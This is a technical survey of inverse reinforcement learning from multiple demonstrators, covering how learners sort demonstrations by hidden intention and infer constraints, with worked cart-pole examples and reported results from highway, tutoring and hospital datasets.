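In multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning, the teachers care about the same things and differ only in how much weight they give each. Suppose that r₁ rewards a steady pole and r₂ rewards reaching the target. One teacher weights them 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.2 and 0.8. If the learner knows these weights and has inferred the teachers' total rewards, T₁ and T₂, it can solve for the objectives:

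r₁ = (0.8T₁ − 0.2T₂)/0.6 and r₂ = (0.8T₂ − 0.2T₁)/0.6

It can then plan for someone who has never given a demonstration. For example, a person who weights the objectives equally has the reward (T₁ + T₂)/2. If T₁ and T₂ are known only up to potential shaping, so is this combination. That ambiguity is harmless as long as the cart and the discount factor stay the same.

Averaging two teachers' rewards and then planning is different from mixing their behaviour. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) considers a learner with two datasets that reflect different priorities. When the learner merged the datasets in various proportions and imitated each mixture, the resulting policies were often not Pareto-optimal, meaning that another policy could do better on one objective without doing worse on any other.

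If the learner doesn't know the weights, it can't tell which objectives the teachers have. The two teachers above could equally well have T₁ and T₂ themselves as their objectives, with each teacher caring about only one. *Learning from Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) infers a list of rewards for each expert, one per objective, and penalises differences between the experts' lists. This penalty pushes the experts towards agreement on what each objective means but leaves their weights free to differ, whereas the penalty in reward network distillation pushes them towards the same priorities.

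Yang and colleagues report that their method performs nearly as well as the experts when the demonstrations are fully labelled with the experts' preferences, and that it remains competitive when labels are scarce or noisy. If a demonstration has no label, a second network predicts the expert's preferences from the demonstration itself. The learner must then infer both the preferences and the rewards from the same behaviour.

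## Highway drivers whose intentions are not labelled

Most methods for learning from several teachers need each demonstration to be labelled with its teacher or style. Recordings of ordinary behaviour rarely have such labels. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a train station, where some people have come to travel and others to pick up a passenger. Even a label with the person's name might not help, since the same driver can be in no hurry one day and late for a meeting the next.

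The learner then has to infer both which runs belong together and what reward explains each group. Either would be much easier to find given the other, because the learner could run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on each known group, or check which known reward best predicts each run.

### Sorting runs and fitting rewards in turn

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues alternate between the two tasks using expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure for data with missing labels.

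1. The learner chooses a number of groups, K. It gives each group j random reward weights θ_j and a random share ρ_j of the runs.
2. It computes how a driver with each group's reward would behave. The driver's policy π_j chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), much as a soft-optimal expert does, with β = 0.5.
3. It computes the probability z_ij that run i belongs to group j. This is ρ_j times the product of π_j(a|s) over all the steps of the run, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the groups.
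4. It refits the groups. The new share ρ_j is the average of z_ij over the runs. The new weights θ_j are the ones that make the runs most likely when run i counts with weight z_ij. The learner then returns to step 2.

The two groups of cart runs from the pooling example show how step 3 works. Their final positions average 0 and 1, both have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the groups are equally common. For a run that ends at 0.4, the ratio of the two bell curves is

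exp((0.6² − 0.4²)/(2 × 0.2²)) = exp(2.5) ≈ 12.2

The run therefore belongs to the group near 0 with probability 12.2/13.2, or about 0.92. If only a fifth of the runs came from that group, the odds would fall to about 3 to 1 and the probability to 0.75.

For step 4, suppose the file holds four runs, which end at −0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The run at 0.4 counts 0.92 towards the group near 0 and 0.08 towards the group near 1, while each of the other runs falls almost entirely into one group. Refitting moves the two averages to 0.13 and 0.96, and raises the share of the group near 0 to 0.73. On the next pass, with the standard deviation still at 0.2, the run at 0.4 belongs to the group near 0 with probability 0.98. Each pass tends to push the probabilities closer to 0 or 1, whether or not the first guess was good.

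A whole run gives the learner far more evidence about which group a driver belongs to than the final position does. If each push is only 5% more likely under one group than the other, a run of 100 pushes gives odds of about 130 to 1 in favour of that group.

The learner can also use the groups to plan for a new driver. It computes the probability that the new run belongs to each group, averages the groups' rewards using those probabilities as weights, and plans with the result. This plan maximises the expected reward given the learner's uncertainty. In the cart example, a run that fits both groups equally well leads to a plan that stops at 0.5, the same compromise that pooling produced, but more evidence about the driver now moves the plan towards 0 or 1.

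### One person driving in four ways

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the method on a five-by-five grid with puddles in the middle. One simulated expert walked around the puddles to reach the goal, and another ignored them. The learner received 12 unlabelled runs, five from the first expert and seven from the second, and had five groups to sort them into. It found two distinct policies, and the other three were copies of these. Runs that either expert could have produced were split between groups, as they should be.

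The highway test used a simulated road with three lanes and an off-road strip on each side. The driver could steer left, steer right or stay in lane. The features were speed, collisions and off-road visits, plus the negative of each. One person drove in four ways:

| Driver | Other cars | Off-road strip |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Avoids them | Avoids it |
| Student | Avoids them | Doesn't mind it |
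| Demolition | Hits every one | Avoids it |
| Nasty | Hits every one | Doesn't mind it |

The runs lasted between ten seconds and two minutes. The learner sorted them into up to six groups over ten passes, then watched a new run by the Student and tried to drive well by the Student's standards. It did better than a learner that used only the new run and one that pooled the new run with all the old ones. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also tried seven different algorithms in the refitting step. The two that maximise likelihood worked best, which makes sense because EM's derivation requires that step to maximise likelihood.

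This is good evidence that sorting demonstrations by intention works better than pooling them when drivers want opposite things. But the same person played all four drivers, so they didn't differ much in skill or habits. Few real drivers are also as easy to tell apart as one who avoids every car and one who hits them all.

### Sharing information between drivers

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives each run its own reward and connects the rewards through a common prior. Because the learner doesn't know this prior in advance, it starts with a distribution over possible priors, called a hyperprior, and uses all the runs to learn what rewards are typical and how much they vary.

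For example, suppose earlier cart drivers had targets around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the estimate from a new driver's only run is 0.7, with an uncertainty of 0.2. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives a combined estimate of (100 × 1 + 25 × 0.7)/125 = 0.94. If the earlier targets had varied more, the new run would have had more weight. Gleave and Habryka's penalty also pulls the estimate for each teacher towards a mean, but they set its strength by hand, whereas here the data determine it.

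Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's simplest algorithm draws many priors at random. From each prior, it draws a reward for every run and a number c that measures how reliably that run's driver picks the best action. It then averages the rewards, giving more weight to draws that better predict all the recorded actions.

Their other model drops the assumption that drivers choose actions by a particular formula. It uses a prior over how far the drivers fall short of optimal, samples policies that fit the recordings, and gives more weight to rewards under which those policies are close to optimal. With a finite list of candidate rewards and K sampled policies, the expected error in the values shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K.

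In the main test, each simulated expert gave one 50-step run in a small random environment, with rewards drawn from a common population. The shared prior produced policies that lost less value than those from learning methods without one, and its advantage grew with the number of experts. A model that assumed a single reward for everyone got slowly worse as more experts were added.

Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, object that exact inference in this model is intractable even for toy problems. A common prior also doesn't sort the drivers into groups, which is a more basic difficulty for highway data. If half of the cart drivers want to be at 0 and half at 1, a bell-shaped prior centres on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.5. A run that suggests a target of 0.9, with an uncertainty of 0.2, then gives an estimate of about 0.84, because the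 prior pulls it slightly towards 0.5, where no driver wants to be.

### Letting the number of groups grow

Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* combines Bayesian inference with sorting runs into groups. It uses a Dirichlet process, a prior over groupings that doesn't limit the number of groups. For each run, the algorithm proposes an existing group with probability proportional to the number of other runs in it, or a new group with probability proportional to a constant α. If α = 1 and the other eleven runs are in groups of eight and three, it proposes the group of eight with probability 8/12, the group of three with probability 3/12, and a new group with probability 1/12.

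The algorithm draws a new group's reward at random from the prior. A run moves to the proposed group if that group's reward predicts the run better than the current group's reward does. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the current one. The algorithm then adjusts each group's reward with a random step that tends towards a better fit, and repeats the process. Averaging over many rounds accounts for uncertainty about both the rewards and the groups.

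If α = 1, the expected number of groups under the prior alone is about three for 12 runs and seven or eight for 1,000. The number of groups can therefore grow with the data, and a new driver can have a reward that no earlier driver had.

Choi and Kim tested this on another simulated highway. One driver liked to drive fast in the left lane, one liked to drive fast in the right lane, and one drove slowly and hit other cars. Each driver gave three runs of 40 steps. The table shows averages over ten sets of data. "Value lost" is how much worse the learned policy does than the best policy for that driver, measured by the driver's own reward.

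| Method | Groups found | Value lost, recorded drivers | Value lost, new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run on its own | – | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM, up to 3 groups | 2.20 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM, up to 6 groups | 3.10 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 3.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 3.10 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when it had the correct number of groups. It often merged drivers, and then did far worse than not grouping the runs at all. Choi and Kim blame local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. In the cart example, an extreme case occurs when both groups start with the same reward and the same share. Every run then belongs half to each group, so every refit gives both groups the pooled reward. Random starting rewards avoid an exact tie, but two groups can still settle on the same drivers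 and leave a third to cover everyone else. Spare groups make this less likely, which may be why six worked better than three here.

Restarting EM doesn't always help. Choi and Kim recorded 12 runs of the video game *Mario Bros* from four players: an expert, a coin collector, an enemy killer and one who hurried to the end. EM was allowed up to eight groups but used only three, even after 100 restarts, and it put two of the enemy killer's runs with the hurrying player's. The Dirichlet process put one of the coin collector's runs with the expert's. It also split the enemy killer's runs into two groups, which both rewarded killing enemies but penalised coins by different amounts (−1.00 and −0.42). This split is a mistake unless the learner needs to know how much the player dislikes coins.

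Arora and colleagues build the grouping into maximum-entropy IRL. Their method finds the most random behaviour that matches each group's features, while favouring solutions that concentrate the runs in few groups. A simulated robot sorted onions in two ways that the researchers had seen on a farm's processing line: picking up and inspecting each onion, or rolling several at once and binning those that looked blemished. The method found two groups in most attempts but only one in a few. EM again converged on wrong rewards, probably because it got stuck at local optima.

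### A hidden input for intention

*Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) describes a learner that sorts behaviour into groups without fitting a reward to each. It extends GAIL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's steps from the expert's. The policy, π(a|s,i), takes the hidden intention i as an extra input, and a second network predicts that intention from a state and an action. The learner earns reward when the classifier mistakes its steps for the expert's, plus a bonus of λ_I log p(i|s,a), where p(i|s,a) is the probability that the second network assigns to the intention the policy was given. The bonus is highest when each intention produces recognisably different behaviour.

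The learner received the demonstrations as single steps in shuffled order, so it couldn't use the fact that all the steps of a run come from one expert. Even so, when the number of possible intentions equalled the number of targets, a simulated arm learned to reach every target in both the two-target and four-target tasks, with the intention determining which target it reached. When the intention could instead be any number in a range, which avoids fixing the number of groups, the arm learned to reach both targets in the first task but only two of the four in the second.

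A simulated two-legged walker learned running forwards, running backwards and jumping as separate behaviours. A more complex humanoid learned to run forwards and to balance almost as well as the experts, but was worse at running backwards. Without the bonus, the walker only jumped and the humanoid only balanced.

Another test gives reason to be cautious about calling these inputs "intentions". Hausman and colleagues gave the arm a single target and demonstrations that all reached it in the same way, but allowed two intentions. The arm learned two different paths to the target. They present this as a way to discover several solutions to a task, which is useful, but the expert had only one goal and one way of reaching it, and the difference between the paths came from the bonus for being distinguishable.

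### Intentions that change during a run

A driver may balance the pole for a while and then head for the target. A method that assigns whole runs to groups must treat this as a mixture of two drivers. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) lets the intention change from step to step. It models the expert with a policy π(a|s,x), which depends on the current intention x, and a rule ζ(x'|s,x), which gives the probability of each next intention.

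Their algorithm also follows the pattern of EM. It finds the most probable sequence of intentions for each run, updates the policy and the switching rule as if those intentions were correct, and repeats. Both updates use IQ-Learn, the imitation method from the cart-pole colour experiments.

The switching rule keeps the learner from inferring a new intention from every odd push. If a cart driver changes intention on 2% of steps, a change is 49 times less likely than no change at any given step. If each push is 1.5 times as likely to come from the target-seeker as from the balancer, the learner needs ten such pushes before a switch becomes the better explanation, because 1.5¹⁰ is about 58.

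Seo and Unhelkar tested this on a task where simulated experts visited several landmarks in any order. Experts in the same position could move in opposite directions, depending on which landmark they were visiting next. In the first table below, experts earned 10 for each new landmark and lost 0.1 per step. "Some labels" means the learner received the true intentions for 20% of the runs.

| Landmarks | Expert | IQ-Learn, no intentions | IDIL, no labels | IDIL, some labels |
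|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.32 | 6.06 | 20.64 | 22.25 |
| 5 | 40.09 | −10.92 | 27.88 | 32.84 |

When some intentions were labelled, IDIL identified the intention correctly on 93% of steps with three landmarks and 83% with five. Seo and Unhelkar also trained it on 44 human runs of a task in which people worked with a robot to carry boxes to a truck. On 22 further human runs, it identified the intention correctly on 60% of steps, compared with about 20% for random guessing. IQ-Learn, which ignores intentions, scored slightly better than IDIL on this task (−65.6 compared with −68.3), so a high task score doesn't show that a learner has inferred people's intentions correctly.

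IDIL needs a list of possible intentions in advance. It is guaranteed to converge only to a local optimum, and only if each update is small and several approximations hold.

### Student and hospital records

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' version of EM works on small sets of discrete states and needs a model of the environment. A hospital can't test a half-trained policy on patients, so the learner must work offline, from existing records alone. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, applies a version called EM-EDM to such records. It keeps EM's sorting step but replaces the IRL step with energy-based distribution matching (EDM). EDM trains one neural network to score the actions in each state, then combines those scores to estimate how often the expert visits that state. The learner can therefore match both the experts' actions and the states they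 reach without simulating the environment.

The first dataset came from an online probability tutor. Before each problem, students chose whether to solve it alone, work on it with the tutor or see a worked solution. Islam selected the 53 students out of 128 who had learned most, as measured by tests before and after, and described each situation with 142 measurements. The task was to predict the students' choices. For the hospital data, which concern preventing septic shock, the table gives the AUC score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms.

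| Data | Measure | One group (EDM) | Several groups (EM-EDM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, cross-validation | Accuracy | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| Students, next year's class | Accuracy | 0.669 | 0.745 |
| MIMIC-III hospital records | AUC / F1 | 0.635 / 0.634 | 0.779 / 0.778 |
| CCHS hospital records | AUC / F1 | 0.553 / 0.631 | 0.605 / 0.607 |
| Mayo Clinic records | AUC / F1 | 0.640 / 0.701 | 0.597 / 0.796 |

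Sorting clearly helped with the students and with MIMIC-III. On the other two hospital datasets, it improved one score and lowered the other. Islam attributes these mixed results to the two datasets' smaller size and less varied behaviour. That is plausible, but three datasets are too few to test it.

The groups are less certain than the predictions. Islam chose the number of groups by adding more until one was empty or the fit stopped improving much. This gave four groups for all 53 students, but five for the 24 students from the earlier class, and two of those five groups had only two members each. The four groups didn't differ in test scores or study time, though this may be because Islam had kept only successful students. Islam also sorted the later class into the five groups. If Islam sorted them using the same choices the model then predicted, picking the best of five policies in hindsight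 would explain part of the gain.

Islam concludes that the students had different reward functions. But EM-EDM returns a policy for each group, and the test measures how well those policies predict choices. The results are evidence that the groups chose differently, which may or may not be because they had different goals.

A related method from 2025, THEMES, allows for students whose priorities change as they learn. It cuts each run into stretches of similar behaviour and sorts those stretches instead of whole runs. Using only 18 runs from one semester, it predicted students' choices in a later semester with an AUC of 0.899.

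### Groups that differ in starting position or skill

EM divides the runs in whatever way lets K rewards predict them better, so the groups can reflect starting positions instead of goals. Suppose that a single driver always steers a cart back towards the centre. Half of the runs start on the left and half on the right, and all of them end before the cart gets there. If the learner assumes that the reward is a multiple of the cart's position x, no single reward fits all the runs, but a positive multiple fits those that start on the left and a negative multiple fits the rest. EM would therefore find two groups, although the driver has only one goal. Adding x² to the features would let one reward fit all the runs.

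With suitable features, EM is less exposed to this problem, because it scores each action given the state and does not score the starting state itself. Hausman and colleagues' bonus does not prevent the problem, because the second network can predict the intention from the state alone. In one of their tests, a robot arm learned to separate grasping a block from pushing it, but the pushing demonstrations all began with the block already in the gripper. The test shows that the arm can learn both skills, but it is weak evidence that the learner can distinguish two intentions that start from the same situation.

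Differences in skill can also look like differences in goals. If one driver picks the better push in a simple choice 95% of the time and another does so 75% of the time, their log-odds are 2.94 and 1.10. A learner that assumes the same β for both, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method does, concludes that the first driver cares 2.7 times as much about the outcome, and may put the two in separate groups. This mistake also affects planning for a new driver, because the group with the larger rewards dominates the weighted average.

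Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf avoid this by giving each run its own reliability c. They also fix the scale of the reward by making its values add up to one, because a larger reward and a larger c have the same effect on behaviour. This handles only drivers whose mistakes follow the assumed formula. A novice who consistently pushes too late or a driver who obeys an extra rule may still end up in a separate group.

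### Correct groups with uncertain rewards

Even if the learner sorts every run correctly, it still has K separate problems of the kind described at the start, each with one free number per state. Observing two experts with different horizons can remove that ambiguity if they have the same reward, because the reward then appears in both sets of equations. Two groups with different rewards don't share that unknown, so sorting their runs leaves 2n free numbers instead of n, where n is the number of states. In the cart example, a learner that sorted the final positions perfectly would still infer that the balancer prefers position 0.

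Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give a similar case. In a single run, the expert crosses the puddle grid by a shortest path that happens to miss the puddles. The expert may have disliked puddles, or may have picked one of many equally short paths at random. Maximum likelihood favours the first explanation because a dislike of puddles makes that path more probable. In Arora and colleagues' onion test, the learner recovered both sorting techniques, but the robot sometimes repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion because the learned reward gave too little weight to the feature that should have prevented this.

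Some differences in reward don't show in the demonstrations, so a learner cannot use them to sort drivers. In the two-state cart, a driver who likes pushing right and a driver who likes being on the right choose every push with the same probabilities. EM, a Dirichlet process and a hidden intention variable would all group them as one driver, no matter how many runs the learner observed. If someone then reversed the controls, the single reward the learner had fitted would be wrong for at least one of them.

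## Cart-pole with forbidden positions

Experts can also differ in the rules they obey, and a rule can produce the same behavior as a preference. Suppose two experts make identical runs, each starting a cart in the middle of the track, pushing it just past 0.2 and balancing the pole there. The first has to keep the cart right of 0.2, and goes no further because moving takes effort. The second can go anywhere but gets a bonus of 1 per step while the cart is between 0.2 and 0.3.

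The two experts act differently once the task changes. If someone offers 2 per step for balancing at 0, the second expert accepts, while the first would refuse any amount. If someone offers 0.5 per step for balancing at 1, the first expert goes there if the payment covers the effort, and the second stays put. A learner that mistakes the rule for a preference may therefore break the rule when the reward is high enough, and one that makes the opposite mistake may turn down offers that the expert would accept.

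### Constraints as limits on a total cost

Researchers usually describe an expert who obeys limits with a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function c(s,a) and a threshold b to the ordinary decision problem. The expert's policy solves

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b

For the first expert above, c could be 1 for every step the cart spends left of 0.2 and 0 for every other step.

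*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates hard and soft constraints with a limit of 3 units of energy. Under a hard constraint, no run may use more than 3 units. Under a soft constraint, the average over all runs may not exceed 3, so an expert could use 1 unit in half of the runs and 5 in the other half. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a constraint as hard when the threshold equals the lowest cost that any run can have, usually zero. Costs are never negative, so the average can be zero only if every run has zero cost.

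Hard constraints are often impossible to satisfy. For example, a cart that starts at 0 breaks the 0.2 rule on its first step. When the cart's motion is partly random, even a careful expert can rarely rule out every violation.

### Inferring a constraint when the reward is known

A learner given neither the reward nor the constraint can explain the same runs with many combinations of the two. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual workaround, which is to assume the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the expert's behaviour.

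Gaurav and colleagues also take the reward as given. Their method, inverse constraint learning (ICL), works as follows.

1. The learner starts with an empty list of policies and an initial cost function, such as zero everywhere.
2. It finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint, and adds it to the list.
3. It changes the cost function to make the cheapest policy on the list as costly as possible, while keeping the expert's total cost at or below b.
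4. It returns to step 2, and stops when the new policy behaves like the expert.

Suppose that balancing the pole earns a reward of 3 on the left of the track, 2 in the middle and 1 on the right, and that the expert always balances it on the right. The learner's first policy goes left. The expert never does, so the learner raises the cost of the left side above the threshold. The next policy goes to the middle, and the learner raises the cost there too. The third policy goes right, like the expert, and the search ends.

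If there were also a far-right position that earned 0.5, the learner would never try it. The expert had a reason to avoid that position anyway, so the learner cannot tell from the runs whether it is forbidden. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three forbidden regions that all fit the same path. They consider the region that explains the expert's detour the most informative. A learner could also forbid everything the expert didn't do, which would always fit the runs but be useless in a new task.

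### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure ends with a policy that generates the same runs as the expert's. They assume that the reward is never negative, the number of possible policies is finite, and no other policy earns exactly the same expected total reward as the expert's.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the procedure stopped at a policy other than the expert's. The constraint always allowed the expert's policy, so every policy on the list earned at least as much reward as the expert's, and by the uniqueness assumption each earned more. Consider a cost proportional to the reward, scaled so that the expert's total cost is b. Every policy on the list would then have a total cost above b, so Step 3 could have ruled out all of them, including the one where the procedure supposedly stopped.

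The cost used in the theorem's proof amounts to a rule against earning more than the expert did. Under the theorem's assumptions, that rule always reproduces the expert's behaviour, but it doesn't identify the forbidden positions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the right constraint.

The theorem also doesn't cover the standard cart-pole reward, which gives the same total to every policy that keeps the pole up.

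The practical version of ICL lacks the guarantee in any case. It uses recordings instead of the expert's exact policy, and neural networks represent both the policy and the cost. In step 3, it raises the average cost of a weighted mixture of the policies, minus a penalty of 15 times any amount by which the expert's cost exceeds b, instead of looking for the lowest-cost policy on the list.

Without the weights, step 3 would push the cost of an action both up and down whenever the learner and the expert both take it. To avoid this, a separate model estimates how typical each step is of the expert, and the mixture gives more weight to policies and runs that look unlike the expert's. Gaurav and colleagues found that this weighting helped only a little. Using only the latest policy, without the mixture or the weights, made the method cycle or diverge in one of their grid tasks.

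### Move Right and Mid

Gaurav and colleagues tested ICL on two versions of cart-pole, with runs of up to 200 steps. In "Move Right", the cart must stay at x ≥ 0.2. In "Mid", the expert may not push the cart right when x ≥ 1 or left when x ≤ −1. Balancing the pole requires pushing the cart in both directions, so an expert who obeys the Mid rule can't keep the pole up for long near either end of the track.

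In both versions, the cart could start where the constraint already applied, so Gaurav and colleagues chose high thresholds, 50 for Move Right and 30 for Mid, to give it time to leave. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 50 allows the cart to spend the first 68 steps of a run left of 0.2, so "must stay" only loosely describes what the Move Right expert had to do.

The experts were simulated policies trained with the true constraint, and each dataset contained 50 runs. One baseline, GAIL-Constraint, adapts the adversarial imitation method GAIL by adding log(1 − c) to the known reward. The other, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), learns only hard constraints. Shehryar Malik and colleagues published it in 2021. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds. "Constraint error" is the mean squared difference between the learned and true costs over a grid of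 positions and actions. "Behaviour mismatch" measures how far the learner's distribution of positions and actions is from the expert's, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Task | Measure | ICL | GAIL-Constraint | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move Right | Constraint error | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.16 |
| Mid | Constraint error | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.03 |
| Move Right | Behaviour mismatch | 1.63 ± 0.89 | 1.80 ± 0.24 | 12.32 ± 0.48 |
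| Mid | Behaviour mismatch | 3.04 ± 1.93 | 7.23 ± 3.88 | 13.21 ± 1.81 |

The true cost is always 0 or 1, so a learner that predicted 0.5 everywhere would have a constraint error of 0.25. Neither baseline did better than this on Mid, but ICL clearly did on both tasks. Good imitation is weak evidence that a learner has found the right constraint. On Move Right, GAIL-Constraint matched the expert's behaviour about as well as ICL did, but its constraint error was six times as large.

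The setup made these tests somewhat easier for ICL. Its cost network received only the cart's position and the push, so it didn't have to learn that the pole's angle was irrelevant. The learner also used a threshold that the experts' runs were known to satisfy. The choice of threshold matters because the network's costs can't exceed 1. Without that cap, the threshold would be arbitrary, since doubling both it and the cost would leave the constraint unchanged. When Gaurav and colleagues raised the threshold in two grid tasks, ICL marked more of the grid as costly and its error rose.

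ICRL may have performed poorly partly because it learns only hard constraints, which are badly suited to a task where carts can start in forbidden positions. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that ICRL may also have needed more tuning.

### Following distance on the highway

Gaurav and colleagues tested the learner on human driving, using about 100 recorded runs from HighD, a dataset of traffic on German highways. They assumed that drivers wanted to reach the end of the road without a collision, and had the learner infer a constraint on speed and on the centre-to-centre distance to the vehicle in front.

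In all three methods' results, the required gap grows with speed. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), it was roughly 60 to 80 metres, or 3 to 4 seconds of driving. Near 40 metres per second (144 km/h), ICL's gap was 125 to 150 metres, still about 3 to 4 seconds, while the baselines' gaps were 160 to 180 metres. The baselines also assigned high costs to some very large gaps, which makes little sense for a safety rule. They assigned high costs to more of the situations the drivers had been in than ICL did.

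ICL's answer is the most plausible of the three, but nobody can measure its error because the true constraint is unknown. The drivers may not have been obeying a constraint at all. A driver who finds tailgating stressful, or is in no hurry, could produce the same recording as one who follows a strict rule about distance.

### What the known reward contributes

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a known reward reveals forbidden actions. If an action would earn more than the expert's choice and the expert never takes it, the action must violate the constraint, because otherwise the expert could have done better. In the example with positions that earn 3, 2 and 1, this rule marks the left and the middle as forbidden.

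The standard cart-pole reward is the same at every position, so the rule has no reward differences to use. The known reward still helps because it implies that the expert has no preference about position. If the expert keeps moving the cart past 0.2 anyway, the learner attributes this to a constraint.

That conclusion is wrong if the expert is the one with the bonus between 0.2 and 0.3. The learner would then infer a forbidden region that doesn't exist, no matter how many runs of the same task it saw. The expert's mistakes can mislead the learner in a similar way. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given suboptimal demonstrations, ICL would find constraints that make those demonstrations optimal.

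Knowing the constraint instead of the reward doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that when a soft-optimal expert obeys safety constraints, the reward may be ambiguous in ways beyond potential shaping. One reason is that a constrained expert acts like an unconstrained one with the reward r − p·c, where c is the cost and p is the penalty per unit of cost that keeps the total cost within the threshold. Even if the learner knows c, it doesn't know p, so a strong preference for going left under a strict limit can look the same as a weak preference under a loose one.

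### Reusing the result as a penalty or as a constraint

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth point out in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a learner can scale c freely, it doesn't need to find p separately in the formula r − p·c. It can use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer the whole penalty p·c at once. On five simulated robot tasks, their basic version violated the constraints less often than an existing constraint learner on most summary measures, and an improved version also earned more reward. But the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude that ordinary IRL is always better.

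Learning a penalty should also take less data. Yue and colleagues derive upper limits on the number of samples each approach needs, and the limit for a constraint is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². This factor is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The extra samples are used to estimate which actions would earn more than the expert's.

The drawback is that a penalty large enough for one task can be too small for another. Liu and colleagues give the example of an expert who always takes a path worth 9 instead of a path worth 10 that passes through a forbidden state. Any penalty above 1 on that state explains the choice. Suppose the learner infers a penalty of 1.5. If the permitted path is worth only 8 in a new task, the learner takes the forbidden path, which is still worth 8.5 after the penalty. A learner that had inferred a hard constraint would stay on the permitted path.

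Yue and colleagues found the same problem in four grid tasks. When they raised the reward at the target from 1 to between 2 and 15 and made the agent's movements more random, policies trained with the old penalties entered forbidden squares. Policies trained with the learned constraints avoided them and earned about as much as the expert. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint keeps the agent away from any action that violates the constraint in both the old and the new task. They can't guarantee this for soft constraints, such as those in the cart-pole tests, but they argue that a soft constraint still works better than a penalty when the reward changes.

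Hugessen and colleagues reply that a learner need not keep the old penalty weight. It can treat the learned function as a cost in the new task and find a new weight that satisfies the threshold. This answers much of the objection, since the failures above come from reusing the old weight. Liu and colleagues doubt that the shortcut then saves much work, because separating the cost from its weight may be as hard as learning a constraint.

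Neither side's experiments can settle whether a constraint or a penalty is right for a particular expert. The learner should transfer a constraint if the expert has to stay right of 0.2. If the expert only prefers to stay there, the learner can use a penalty of the right size to predict what the expert would do for a higher reward. When the learner can't tell which is true, a constraint is usually safer, because wrongly avoiding the left side tends to do less harm than wrongly entering it.

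### Confidence and the number of demonstrations

Most constraint learners return a single constraint, however few runs they are trained on. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The method aims to return a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one.

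For each possible run, the method estimates the probability that the run is safe and represents the uncertainty of that estimate with a beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown probabilities. It then uses a low percentile of this distribution (the 10th for 90% confidence), whereas earlier methods use the mean.

Suppose there are nine observations that a run is safe and none that it is unsafe. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 0.91, but the 10th percentile is only 0.79. With 99 safe observations and no unsafe ones, the figures are 0.99 and 0.98. The constraint is therefore strict when data are scarce and loosens as more demonstrations arrive.

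This also lets the user tell whether there are enough demonstrations. If the best policy under the inferred constraint earns too little reward, the user can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence. For a simulated walking robot at 80% confidence, the share of runs that violated the true constraint was below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 70% confidence, the share of runs with violations was below 30% in four of five robot tasks. Every method struggled on the fifth, a pendulum task.

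These results show that the confidence setting controls caution. They are less direct evidence about the learned constraint, since a policy can have few violations even when the constraint is too loose in places the policy rarely visits. The stated confidence also depends on the reward being correct. If the expert prefers positions to the right of 0.2, the method can become very confident in a constraint that doesn't exist.

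Other researchers try to make better use of the data. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) defines the set of all constraints that fit an expert's behaviour and gives two exploration strategies with limits on the number of samples they need. But exploration can be dangerous, because a learner that hasn't yet learned the constraint may violate it.

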